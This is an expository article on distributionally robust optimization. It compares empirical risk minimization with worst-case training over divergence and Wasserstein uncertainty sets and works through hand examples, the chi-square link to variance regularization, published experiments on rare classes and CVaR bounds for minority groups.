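# Distributionally robust optimization: training a model for the worst distribution in an uncertainty set

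## Training for the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a method for choosing a decision, or the parameters of a statistical model, when the data's exact probability distribution is unknown. It finds each decision's highest expected loss across a set of candidate distributions, then picks the decision for which that loss is lowest. Operations researchers developed DRO for problems such as ordering stock and dividing money among investments. Machine learning researchers adopted it mainly because the data a model is used on often differ from the data it was trained on.

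Ordinary training makes no allowance for such a difference. Its usual form, empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on the training sample $z_1, \dots, z_n$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

For a classifier, each $z_i$ is an input together with its label, and $\ell(\theta; z_i)$ measures how poorly the model with parameters $\theta$ performs on it. ERM is justified by the assumption that later data will come from the same distribution $P$ as the sample, so that with enough points the sample average is close to the expected loss in use. If the distribution changes, ERM offers no protection, as *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) observes. An average can also hide a weakness that exists before any change. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance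 via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) mentions speech recognition systems that are inaccurate for people with minority accents. If these speakers account for two per cent of the recordings, even a very high error rate on them barely changes the training average, and the problem becomes visible only when more of them start to use the system.

DRO puts a worst case where ERM has an average:

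$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\,\mathcal U}\;\mathbb E_{Q}[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad \mathcal U=\{Q:\ D(Q,\hat P_n)\le\rho\}$$

Here $\hat P_n$ is the empirical distribution, which gives every training point the weight $1/n$. $D$ measures how far another distribution $Q$ lies from it, and $\rho$ is the radius. $\mathcal U$ is the uncertainty set, which the operations research literature calls the "ambiguity set". The formula can be read as a game. The learner first chooses $\theta$, and then an adversary who knows $\theta$ picks the distribution in the set on which $\theta$ performs worst. "Adversary" is only a name for the inner maximization, and Rahimian and Mehrotra, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this second player nature. Because the learner cannot change $\theta$ afterwards, it has to find one model that performs tolerably on every distribution in the set.

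If the distribution in use lies inside a set drawn around the true training distribution, the expected loss in use cannot exceed the worst-case expected loss over that set. The DRO solution makes this bound as small as possible. The bound does not apply to distributions outside the set. Even inside the set, the robust model is not guaranteed to beat the ERM model on a particular distribution, as Duchi and Namkoong concede for shifts that are not the worst case. If the distribution in use is the same as the training distribution, the robust model will usually be somewhat worse.

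### Two ways to measure distance

Most of the sets in use are balls around the training data, and they differ in the choice of $D$. An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same point. Take the ratio $q/p$, which is above 1 wherever $Q$ makes a point more common than $P$ does, apply a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and average under $P$:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb E_{P}\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q(Z)}{p(Z)}\right)\right]$$

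With $f(t)=(t-1)^2/2$ this is the chi-square divergence, and with $f(t)=t\log t$ it is the KL divergence. (*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) omits the factor of one half, so the equivalent radius in its convention is twice as large.) The two divergences nearly agree for small changes in the distribution but differ for large ones, because $f$ determines how heavily they penalize increasing the weight of something rare. Raising a group from 0.1 per cent of the data to 10 per cent gives a chi-square divergence of about 4.9 but a KL divergence of only about 0.37, so a KL ball of the same radius leaves an adversary much freer to concentrate on rare points.

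A Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to travel. Kuhn and colleagues use the picture of two piles of sand: one reshapes the first pile into the second by carrying sand from place to place, and the distance is the cheapest total bill. A transport cost $c(z,z')$ gives the price of moving one unit of mass from $z'$ to $z$. A transport plan $\gamma$ is a joint distribution that records how much mass goes from where to where, so that its two marginals are $Q$ and $P$. Then

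$$W_c(Q,P)=\min_{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{(Z,Z')\sim\gamma}\,[\,c(Z,Z')\,]$$

The common p-Wasserstein distance takes the $p$-th power of an ordinary distance as its cost and the $p$-th root of the result.

Suppose that all training data sit at the number 0 and all later data at 0.1. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, with transport cost equal to distance, is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite because the training distribution never produces 0.1, and the divergence does not depend on how close the points are. The field uses this contrast to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty set. A support-preserving set contains only distributions that reweight the points or inputs already present in the reference distribution. A support-expanding set also contains distributions that put probability on inputs outside the reference distribution's support.

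Chi-square and KL balls contain only distributions supported where the nominal distribution is, while Wasserstein balls also allow new points. An f-divergence ball excludes new points when $f(t)$ grows faster than $t$. For the total variation distance, $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ grows only linearly, so the ball admits new points unless the modeller rules them out separately, as much of the literature does.

### Four losses by hand

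To illustrate the radius, suppose a model has losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four training points. ERM gives each point weight 1/4, so the average loss is $(0+1+2+5)/4 = 2$.

Now let an adversary move some weight $\varepsilon$ onto the last point and take it equally from the other three. The last point has weight $1/4+\varepsilon$, the others $1/4-\varepsilon/3$ each, and the average becomes

$$5\left(\tfrac14+\varepsilon\right)+(0+1+2)\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}\right)=2+4\varepsilon$$

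So any weight that moves raises the average. With $\varepsilon=0.15$, the weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, and the average is 2.6.

The radius limits $\varepsilon$. The ratios $q/p$ are $1+4\varepsilon$ for the last point and $1-4\varepsilon/3$ for the rest, so the chi-square divergence from equal weights is

$$\frac14\cdot\frac12\left[(4\varepsilon)^2+3\left(\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{3}\right)^2\right]=\frac{8\varepsilon^2}{3}$$

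A radius $\rho$ therefore permits $\varepsilon$ up to $\sqrt{3\rho/8}$, and the average can climb to $2+\sqrt{6\rho}$.

| Radius $\rho$ | Largest $\varepsilon$ | Weight on the last point | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 2.24 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 2.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

At radius 0 this is ERM. At 1.5 the adversary can put all the probability on the single worst point, so a larger radius changes nothing. Rahimian and Mehrotra describe the same two extremes in general terms. The problem is ordinary optimization under the true distribution if the set contains only that distribution, and the older robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome, if the set contains every distribution on the possible outcomes.

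The adversary can do slightly better than taking equally from the other three points if it takes most of the weight from the point with loss 0 and none from the point with loss 2. Weights of about 0.16, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.39 have nearly the same divergence, 0.06, and an average loss of about 2.65. The exact optimum can be found from the dual form of the chi-square ball, which replaces the search over weights with a minimization over one or two numbers.

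Suppose the learner can also choose a second model, whose loss is 2.2 on all four points. ERM selects the first model because its average loss is 2. Reweighting the points can't change the second model's average loss, but at a radius of 0.01 it can raise the first model's to 2.24, so DRO selects the second. Whether that is wise depends on whether anything like the reweighted distribution will ever occur, which the formula can't determine.

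### What the radius is for

People use the min-max objective for two purposes, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is to guard against sampling error. Even if the distribution $P$ stays the same between training and use, a sample of $n$ points represents it imperfectly, and ERM can overfit to the sample. The second is to guard against a real change in the distribution. Duchi and Namkoong separate the two by the radius of the uncertainty set, which shrinks like $\rho/n$ when the aim is good performance on $P$ and stays fixed when the aim is robustness to shift.

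To account for sampling error, the radius can be chosen to give a desired confidence level. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, take the largest and the smallest expected loss over an f-divergence ball of radius $\rho/n$ around the sample and minimize each over the model's parameters. They show that the two results form a confidence interval for the lowest loss achievable on $P$. For 95 per cent coverage, in the limit of large samples and when the best model is unique, $\rho$ should be 3.84, the 95 per cent quantile of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Their $f$ is twice the one defined above, so under the definition above the radius is $1.92/n$. The interval has this coverage even though the ball generally doesn't contain $P$. If the data are continuous, $P$ gives probability to values that aren't in the sample, so no reweighting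 of the $n$ points can equal it.

As $n$ grows, the ball shrinks toward the sample and the robust problem approaches the ordinary one, as it should if the ball is a correction for estimation error. For example, in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), the valid radius is the sum of an estimation error and an error from representing a distribution by finitely many scenarios. Both go to zero as data and scenarios accumulate.

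For a real shift the same behaviour is a defect. Suppose that a group makes up 10 per cent of the training data and 20 per cent of the cases in use. The chi-square divergence between the two mixtures is

$$\tfrac12\left[0.1\,(2-1)^2+0.9\left(\tfrac{0.8}{0.9}-1\right)^2\right]\approx 0.056$$

and it is 0.056 whether the developer has a thousand examples or a billion. With a thousand, the sampling-error radius is 0.0019, about 29 times too small to cover the change. Collecting more data makes the shortfall worse. Li and colleagues draw the consequence for the theory: most existing generalization bounds need a radius that vanishes, which makes DRO a remedy for overfitting and says little about shifts of any size. So a guarantee for a shrinking ball shouldn't count as evidence that a method copes with a changed world.

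With a fixed radius, the robust solution stays different from the ERM solution however much data arrives, and someone has to choose that radius. Li and colleagues derive a bound for Wasserstein balls that shows the trade-off in this choice. For ERM, the bound on excess loss under the new distribution grows with the distance between the old and new distributions. For DRO, the bound replaces this distance with the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the ball, but adds a penalty that grows with the radius. A larger ball is more likely to include the new distribution, but it may also protect against changes that never happen. Because these are upper bounds, they explain the trade-off but don't prove that DRO has lower loss than ERM in any given case.

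We cannot determine the right radius from the sample alone, because it contains no future data. Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of $f$ and $\rho$ an important open question. Their heuristic is to split the training data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets, for instance by label or size of loss, and pick the values that do well across them. This uses variation within the data as a proxy for later change, which seems reasonable when future data is a new mixture of familiar cases, but much less so when it includes new kinds of cases.

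Neither choice of radius addresses corrupted training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes this contamination from sampling error and distribution shift, and recommends DRO for the latter two, which harm performance after the model is trained.

### From Wald to balls around data

The worst-case rule predates these methods. In work from 1939 to 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed ranking decisions by their worst possible outcome. His rule needs no probabilities, so it can be used when none are known, but a single unlikely disaster can determine the decision.

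In RAND's 1958 study *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem*, Herbert Scarf considered the worst distribution instead of the worst outcome. He studied a merchant who must buy stock before knowing the demand, which is now known as the newsvendor problem. Scarf supposed that the merchant knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Kuhn and colleagues report that researchers widely regard this study as the field's first paper. Delage and Ye named the field distributionally robust optimization in 2010.

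Economists arrived at the same rule by studying preferences. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, one urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls and another holds red and blue in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of red in the second urn can explain this, because if red has a probability below one half, blue has a probability above it. Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) explains the preference by assuming that a person considers a set of probabilities and values each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the share of red might be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, a bet that pays 100 dollars is worth 40 dollars in the worst case on either colour, compared with 50 for the known urn (counting utility in dollars). Kuhn and colleagues cite this theory, along with psychological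 and neuroscientific findings of ambiguity aversion, in support of the worst-case criterion. This support is limited, because people's dislike of unknown odds shows that the rule reflects a recognizable preference but leaves open whether models trained by it do better on later data.

For decades after Scarf, most uncertainty sets were moment sets like his, which contain every distribution with given means, variances or similar quantities. Their weakness is that very different distributions can share the same moments. For example, if demand has mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the set includes a distribution in which demand is always 60, 100 or 140, with probabilities 1/8, 3/4 and 1/8. A shop with years of varied sales records can rule out this distribution, but it stays in the set no matter how many records the shop has.

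In 2013, Ben-Tal, den Hertog and others instead defined the uncertainty set as all distributions within a given f-divergence of a reference distribution, usually the empirical one. The radius of this set can shrink as data accumulate. They also restricted the set to reweightings of the points in the reference distribution. With $n$ training points, finding the worst distribution then means choosing $n$ weights, which is a finite convex problem.

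## The chi-square ball as a convex form of variance regularization

Two models can have the same average loss on a training sample for different reasons. One may lose about the same amount on every point, while the other does very well on most points and badly on a few. The second average is the less reliable guide to the loss in use, because another sample of the same size could easily have held more of the bad cases. Standard bounds on the expected loss $R(\theta)$ under the true distribution reflect this. With high probability they hold for every $\theta$ at once, and they have the form

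$$R(\theta)\;\le\;\bar\ell(\theta)+C_1\sqrt{\frac{s^2(\theta)}{n}}+\frac{C_2}{n}$$

where $\bar\ell(\theta)$ is the average training loss and $s^2(\theta)$ the variance of the loss. ERM minimizes only the first term. Maurer and Pontil proposed minimizing the first two together, but the variance term usually makes the problem non-convex, so a solver can get stuck in a local minimum. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that minimizing the worst average over a small chi-square ball has nearly the same effect and stays convex whenever the loss is convex in $\theta$.

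### The dual form of a divergence ball

The dual form, which replaces the search over weights with one over two numbers, works for every f-divergence. Give the ball the radius $\rho/n$, and write $w_i=nq_i$ for the ratio of a point's new weight to its old one. The adversary solves

$$\max_{w\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i=1,\qquad \frac1n\sum_i f(w_i)\le\frac{\rho}{n}$$

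Now replace the two constraints with prices: $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of divergence, and $\eta$ for each unit of total weight. The objective becomes

$$\frac1n\sum_i\big[w_i(\ell_i-\eta)-\lambda f(w_i)\big]+\lambda\frac{\rho}{n}+\eta$$

and the adversary can choose each weight separately. The best choice makes the bracket equal to $\lambda f^*\big((\ell_i-\eta)/\lambda\big)$, where $f^*(s)=\max_{t\ge 0}\{st-f(t)\}$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. For any prices, the total is at least as large as the true worst average, since weights that satisfy the constraints lose nothing from the price terms. The adversary's problem is a concave maximization, and equal weights satisfy the divergence limit with room to spare, so the lowest total matches the worst average exactly:

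$$\max_{Q}\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\;\left\{\frac1n\sum_i\lambda f^*\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\right)+\lambda\frac{\rho}{n}+\eta\right\}$$

Duchi and colleagues credit this result to Ben-Tal and his co-authors. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the right-hand side is jointly convex in $\theta$, $\lambda$ and $\eta$, so a single minimization replaces the min-max problem. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) lists the dual among the lemmas behind a method for language models.

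For the KL divergence, $f(t)=t\log t$ and $f^*(s)=e^{s-1}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero removes $\eta$ and leaves

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda\log\!\left(\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\right)+\lambda\frac{\rho}{n}\right\},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}$$

The worst distribution weights each point in proportion to the exponential of its loss divided by $\lambda$. For the earlier losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5, with $\lambda=2$, the exponentials are 1, 1.65, 2.72 and 12.18, which give weights of about 0.06, 0.09, 0.15 and 0.69. The average loss under these weights is about 3.87, and their KL divergence from equal weights is about 0.46, so $\lambda=2$ corresponds to a ball of that radius. A larger $\lambda$ brings the weights closer to equal, and as $\lambda$ falls to zero the weight concentrates on the largest loss. For any positive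 $\lambda$, every point keeps some weight, however small its loss.

A chi-square ball can drop points altogether. Its conjugate is $f^*(s)=\tfrac12\big[\max(s+1,0)^2-1\big]$, and minimizing over $\lambda$ leaves one number to find, a threshold that is $\eta$ shifted by $\lambda$:

$$\max_{Q}\,\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\eta}\;\left\{\sqrt{1+\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\left(\frac1n\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2\right)^{1/2}+\eta\right\}$$

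Points with losses below the threshold get no weight. Above it, weight rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold.

To train a model, one computes the worst weights for the current $\theta$, then takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. Each step requires the loss on every training point, so large datasets require other algorithms.

### From weights to variance

The link with variance takes only the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Write each weight as $q_i=1/n+u_i$. The changes $u_i$ sum to zero, so the reweighted average is

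$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$$

The chi-square divergence of these weights is $\tfrac n2\sum_i u_i^2$, so a radius of $\rho/n$ allows $\sum_i u_i^2\le 2\rho/n^2$. By Cauchy-Schwarz,

$$\sum_i u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt{2\rho}}{n}\cdot\sqrt{n s^2}=\sqrt{\frac{2\rho s^2}{n}}$$

Equality needs the changes to be proportional to the deviations of the losses from their mean, which gives

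$$nq_i=1+\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{n}}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}$$

These are valid weights if none of them is negative. In that case the worst average equals the ordinary average plus $\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$.

The four losses have mean 2 and variance 3.5. At $\rho/n=0.1$ the weights, multiplied by $n$, are about 0.52, 0.76, 1 and 1.72, and the worst average is $2+\sqrt{0.7}\approx2.84$. The weight on the point with loss 0 shrinks as the ball grows and reaches zero at a radius of 0.4375. Past that radius the formula overestimates the worst average. For example, at a radius of 1.5 it gives 5.24, which is above the true maximum of 5.

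Duchi and Namkoong bound the error this causes. If the losses lie in a range of width $M$, the formula overstates the worst average by at most $2M\rho/n$, which is of smaller order than the penalty. With enough data and variance, the error is exactly zero with high probability. Duchi and colleagues show that every f-divergence that is smooth near $t=1$ gives the same penalty to first order, up to a factor that depends on the curvature of $f$ there. Chi-square and KL have the same curvature, so small balls of either kind are nearly interchangeable. Even at the KL radius of 0.46, the formula gives 3.79, close to the exact value of 3.87.

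### Why one form is convex and the other is not

A weighted average of convex losses with fixed non-negative weights is convex in $\theta$. The robust objective is the maximum of many such averages, and a maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust objective is convex at every radius.

The standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex in $\theta$. Duchi and Namkoong give the example of the loss $|\theta-X|$, with $X$ equally likely to be $-2$, $-1$, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation of this loss is 0.75 at $\theta=0$, falls to 0.71 at $\theta=\pm\tfrac14$, and is 1.41 whenever $\theta$ is outside the range of the data. It is not convex, because a convex function on the whole line that levels off in both directions must be constant.

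The problem arises because variance penalizes unusually low losses as well as unusually high ones. The derivative of the penalized average $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2\rho s^2/n}$ with respect to a single loss $\ell_i$ is the weight $q_i$ given by the Cauchy-Schwarz formula. When $q_i$ is negative, the penalized objective therefore improves as the model does worse on that point. The chi-square ball excludes negative weights, so it agrees with the variance penalty except where the penalty would reward higher losses. When the loss is linear in the decision, as in Markowitz's portfolio problem, the direct penalty is harmless because it is already convex, as Duchi and colleagues note.

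### Certificates and faster rates

The expansion makes the robust training objective an upper estimate of the expected loss on new data. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with probability at least $1-C_1e^{-\rho}$, the expected loss of the robust model exceeds its worst-case training average by no more than $C_2\rho/n$. ERM's training average lacks this property and tends to be too low, because the search favours parameters that happen to suit the training sample. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) call this bias the optimizer's curse in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*.

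The constants hide a condition on the size of the model. For continuous data the ball does not contain $P$, so the proof must control the sampling error of all candidate models at once, and $\rho$ must grow with the richness of the model class. For linear models with $d$ parameters, one version of the theorem needs $\rho$ of order $d\log n$ and also $\rho\le n$, so it gives no guarantee when there are more parameters than data points. Liu and colleagues construct a case with continuous data in which a KL ball alone fails to bound the losses of all decisions at once at the intended rate. They fix this by combining the KL divergence with a distance such as the Wasserstein distance, so that the set also contains points close to the observed ones.

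A second theorem compares the robust model with the best available compromise between expected loss and variance:

$$R(\hat\theta_{\text{rob}})\;\le\;\min_\theta\left\{R(\theta)+2\sqrt{\frac{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell(\theta;Z))}{n}}\right\}+\frac{C\rho}{n}$$

If some model's loss is low and almost constant, the square-root term nearly vanishes and the excess loss is of order $\rho/n$. The usual general guarantee for ERM is of order $1/\sqrt n$.

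Duchi and Namkoong show that the difference can appear in the actual losses and not only in the bounds. In their example, the task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with probability $\delta$ and otherwise $-1$ or 1 with equal probability. The loss is $|\theta-x|-|x|$, and its expectation for $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 is $\delta|\theta|$, so the right answer is 0. ERM returns the sample median, which is 1 or $-1$ whenever more than half the observations equal that value. With $\delta=1/\sqrt n$ this happens with probability at least 0.088 for any $n\ge20$, and the excess loss is then $1/\sqrt n$. At $\theta=0$ the loss is zero for every observation, so the adversary cannot raise it by reweighting them. With $\rho=3\log n$ the robust estimate has an excess loss of at most $45\log n/n$, with probability at least $1-4/n$.

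Because the constant 45 is large, $45\log n/n$ only falls below $1/\sqrt n$ at around 330,000 observations. The robust estimate may well outperform ERM with fewer observations, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Duchi and Namkoong describe the example as specially constructed.

### Intervals from the same ball

At a radius of $1.92/n$, which gives the 95 per cent interval of Duchi and colleagues, the penalty is $\sqrt{3.84\,s^2/n}$, or 1.96 standard errors. To first order, the method therefore reproduces the textbook interval around the average loss. If only the upper limit matters, a radius of $1.35/n$ is enough for 95 per cent confidence, and the limit lies about 1.64 standard errors above the average.

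The approach generalizes Owen's empirical likelihood, which builds a confidence set for a mean from all reweightings of the sample that are not too unlikely. It requires no separate estimate of the variance, because the ball adjusts to it, and its interval for a non-negative loss never includes negative values. The lower end of the interval is hard to compute, because minimizing jointly over the model and the weights is not a convex problem. Duchi and colleagues instead keep the ERM model fixed and minimize only over the weights. They prove that coverage is still exact in the limit when the best model is unique.

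Their simulations, with 1,250 runs for each setting, indicate how large a sample may be needed to approach that limit. In a portfolio problem with 20 assets, the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value in 75 per cent of runs with 20 observations and in 95 per cent with 1,000. For a newsvendor who stocks several products, the figures were 30 and 93 per cent. On a heavy-tailed problem, coverage was 53 per cent with 1,000 observations, 67 per cent with 10,000, and 94 per cent only with 100,000. Ordinary normal intervals had 98 per cent coverage on the same problem with 1,000 observations. The lower coverage is probably because reweighting cannot produce a loss larger than the largest in the sample, and samples of heavy-tailed data often miss the most important values.

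### The price in smooth problems

ERM is hard to beat when the expected loss is smooth and curves upward around a single best $\theta$. Duchi and Namkoong find that in this case the robust estimate has the same sampling variance as ERM, plus a bias of order $\sqrt{\rho/n}$ that grows with how steeply the standard deviation of the loss changes near the best parameters. ERM's expected excess loss is of order $1/n$, and the bias adds a term of order $\rho/n$. Both terms shrink at the same rate as $n$ grows, so the relative disadvantage remains. Linear regression with a correct model and Gaussian noise has no first-order bias, because the standard deviation of the loss is flat at the true parameters.

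Later work generalizes this point. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (2021) argues that data-driven methods cannot improve on ERM when compared by second-order stochastic dominance, a ranking that every risk-averse decision maker would accept. *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization* (2026) starts from a no-free-lunch result of this kind and also considers the optimistic counterpart of DRO, which minimizes the *lowest* average loss over the ball. For the chi-square ball, this only changes the sign of the variance term from plus to minus. In a smooth problem, the resulting bias has the same size as DRO's but the opposite direction. The added loss depends on the square of the bias, so it is the same for both methods. The robust penalty therefore does not generally give better estimates in such problems, though it may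 still be useful as a safeguard.

The smooth theory does not apply to the median example and others like it, because the best model's loss doesn't vary at all and the standard deviation therefore has a sharp kink at that model. The penalty pulls the estimate to the kink and holds it there. Duchi and Namkoong's simulation works the same way. Its loss is $\tfrac12\|\theta-v\|^2+x^\top(\theta-v)$, with $x$ a vector of 50 random signs, so the loss at the right answer $v$ is zero whatever $x$ is. With 100 observations, the average excess loss was 0.042 for ERM and 0.0076 for the robust method. With 1,000, it was 0.0042 for ERM and zero up to rounding error for the robust method. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that the setting favours their method. Liu and colleagues likewise say that the strength of small divergence balls lies in problems where the loss varies little.

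Favoring a loss that varies less can also lead to a worse estimate. Suppose that $X$ is $B$ with probability slightly above one half and $-B$ otherwise, and the loss is again $|\theta-X|$. The best guess is $\theta=B$, but the loss doesn't vary at $\theta=0$, where it is always $B$. ERM sometimes picks $\theta=-B$, the worst guess. The robust estimate tends to stay at $\theta=0$, which avoids the worst guess but also keeps it from finding the best one.

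### Two experiments on rare classes

Duchi and Namkoong tested the method on two classification problems in which some labels are rarer than others. The first is to predict whether the protease of HIV-1 will cut a protein at a given place. The dataset has 6,590 examples, 1,360 of them positive, with 50,960 features each. They trained linear classifiers with the logistic loss, under a fixed limit on the size of the parameters, on 50 random splits with nine tenths of the data for training. The test results were:

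| $\rho$ | Error, rare class (%) | Error, common class (%) | Overall error (%) | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 18.79 | 3.17 | 6.39 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 17.04 | 3.02 | 5.92 | 0.176 |
| 1,000 | 16.33 | 3.20 | 5.92 | 0.194 |
| 10,000 | 14.65 | 3.32 | 5.67 | 0.303 |

The rare class gains about four percentage points, and the common class loses almost nothing. The overall gain is small, about five proteins in a test set of 659, and Duchi and Namkoong caution that results vary considerably between splits.

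Two features of the table fit badly with the theory. First, the best row has a radius of 10,000/5,931, or about 1.7, some 5,000 times the radius for a 95 per cent interval. A ball that large lets the adversary raise the rare class from 21 to about 95 per cent of the data. The guarantees above concern much smaller balls and, in the version that counts parameters, smaller models, so this result seems more like protection against a large shift in the mix of cases than a correction for sampling error. Second, the logistic loss, the surrogate used in training, rises by more than three quarters on test data while the error rate falls. Duchi and Namkoong report that they cannot explain this, and two datasets are too few to settle whether such gains hold for error rates in general.

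The second experiment uses 804,414 news articles from the Reuters RCV1 corpus, with 47,236 features that record which words appear. Each article belongs to one or more of four categories. Economics is the rarest, with about 15 per cent of the articles. Duchi and Namkoong trained a separate classifier for each category on one tenth of the data and tested it on the rest, and they repeated this ten times. Recall is the share of Economics articles that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of the articles it labels as Economics that belong to that category. The last column is calculated from the other two.

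| $\rho$ | Economics recall (%) | Economics precision (%) | False alarms per 1,000 Economics articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 67.56 | 89.00 | 83 |
| 1,000 | 70.39 | 87.81 | 98 |
| 10,000 | 72.36 | 87.58 | 103 |
| 100,000 | 76.78 | 86.56 | 119 |
| 1,000,000 | 79.71 | 74.80 | 269 |

The trade-off looks favourable up to $\rho=100{,}000$, where the classifier finds 92 more articles and raises 36 more false alarms per 1,000 Economics articles. Precision over all four categories also rises, from 92.70 to 94.16 per cent. The next increase in $\rho$ finds only 29 more articles and adds about 150 false alarms, and overall precision drops to 91.19 per cent. At that setting the radius is about 12, so the adversary can put all the weight on the hardest 4 per cent of the articles, and training does little to keep the classifier accurate on the rest.

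In both problems the training labels identify the rare class, so one could give its examples more weight, or lower the classifier's threshold for predicting it, without any adversary. Duchi and Namkoong compare their method with ERM and with limits on the size of the parameters, but not with these simpler remedies. The experiments therefore show that the robust objective shifts weight toward rare cases without anyone specifying which they are, but not whether it is the best way to do so when they are known.

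Large radii also make the objective harder to estimate. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) bounds the gap between the worst-case average on a sample and its value on the true distribution. For a chi-square ball of radius $r$, the bound grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2r}$, which also appears in the dual form, but its rate in $n$ is unchanged. At the radius of the best HIV-1 result, the factor is about 2.1, a modest increase if the bound is tight, though it often isn't. In one of the paper's experiments, with losses between 0 and 1 and a divergence closer to KL, the bound stayed above 1 even for the largest sample, and the choice of divergence affected the bound more than it affected the observed gap.

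A practical drawback of the chi-square ball is that few people can say what a radius of 1.7 means for their data. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (2026) calls the ball a natural choice for its regression method and notes that it reduces to a variance penalty at small radii. The paper instead uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of cases, because a tail average is easier to interpret.

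## Tail losses and minority groups without labels

CVaR has one parameter, $\alpha$, the fraction of worst cases it averages over. For example, a developer who wants a model to work for any group that makes up at least a fifth of its users can set $\alpha=1/5$. For the four losses 0, 1, 2 and 5 and $\alpha=1/2$, CVaR is the average of the two largest, $(2+5)/2=3.5$. At $\alpha=1$ it is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ falls toward zero it approaches the largest loss. In finance, CVaR is also called expected shortfall and measures the risk of a portfolio.

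### The dual and the guarantee for groups

The uncertainty set behind CVaR contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. With $n$ training points, this caps each weight at $1/(\alpha n)$. The dual form follows from the cap in one step. For any number $\eta$ and any allowed weights,

$$\sum_i q_i\ell_i=\eta+\sum_i q_i(\ell_i-\eta)\;\le\;\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)$$

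because the right-hand side drops the negative terms and raises every other weight to the cap. The two sides are equal if $\eta$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, since the adversary then puts the full cap on every loss above $\eta$ and nothing on the losses below it. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb E[\max(\ell-\eta,0)]}{\alpha}\right\}$$

In the example, $\eta=2$ gives $2+0.75/0.5=3.5$, while $\eta=0$ and $\eta=3$ both give 4.

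Suppose that a group makes up a share $\beta\ge\alpha$ of the distribution $P$. Then $P$ is a mixture in which the group's distribution $P_g$ has weight $\beta$, so no outcome can be more than $1/\beta$ times as likely in the group as in $P$. Since $1/\beta\le1/\alpha$, the set contains $P_g$, and the group's average loss is at most the CVaR. This argument depends only on the group's size, so it covers every group with a share of at least $\alpha$ at once, including overlapping groups and groups that nobody has named. Duchi and Namkoong also state the converse, that every distribution in the set is a subpopulation with a share of at least $\alpha$, so the CVaR is exactly the average loss of the worst such subpopulation.

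A chi-square ball gives the same protection if it is large enough. Let $L$ be the ratio of $P_g$ to $P$, which has mean 1 under $P$ and never exceeds $1/\beta$. Then $L^2\le L/\beta$, and

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_P[(L-1)^2]=\tfrac12\left(\mathbb E_P[L^2]-1\right)\le\tfrac12\left(\tfrac1\beta-1\right)$$

A radius of $(1/\alpha-1)/2$ is therefore enough for every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. This radius is 2 for a 20 per cent group and 49.5 for a 1 per cent group. A smaller radius isn't enough if the group has no cases in common with the rest of the population. The ball also contains distributions that aren't subpopulations of this size, so its bound is looser. For the four losses and $\alpha=1/2$, the worst average over the ball is 3.87 instead of 3.5.

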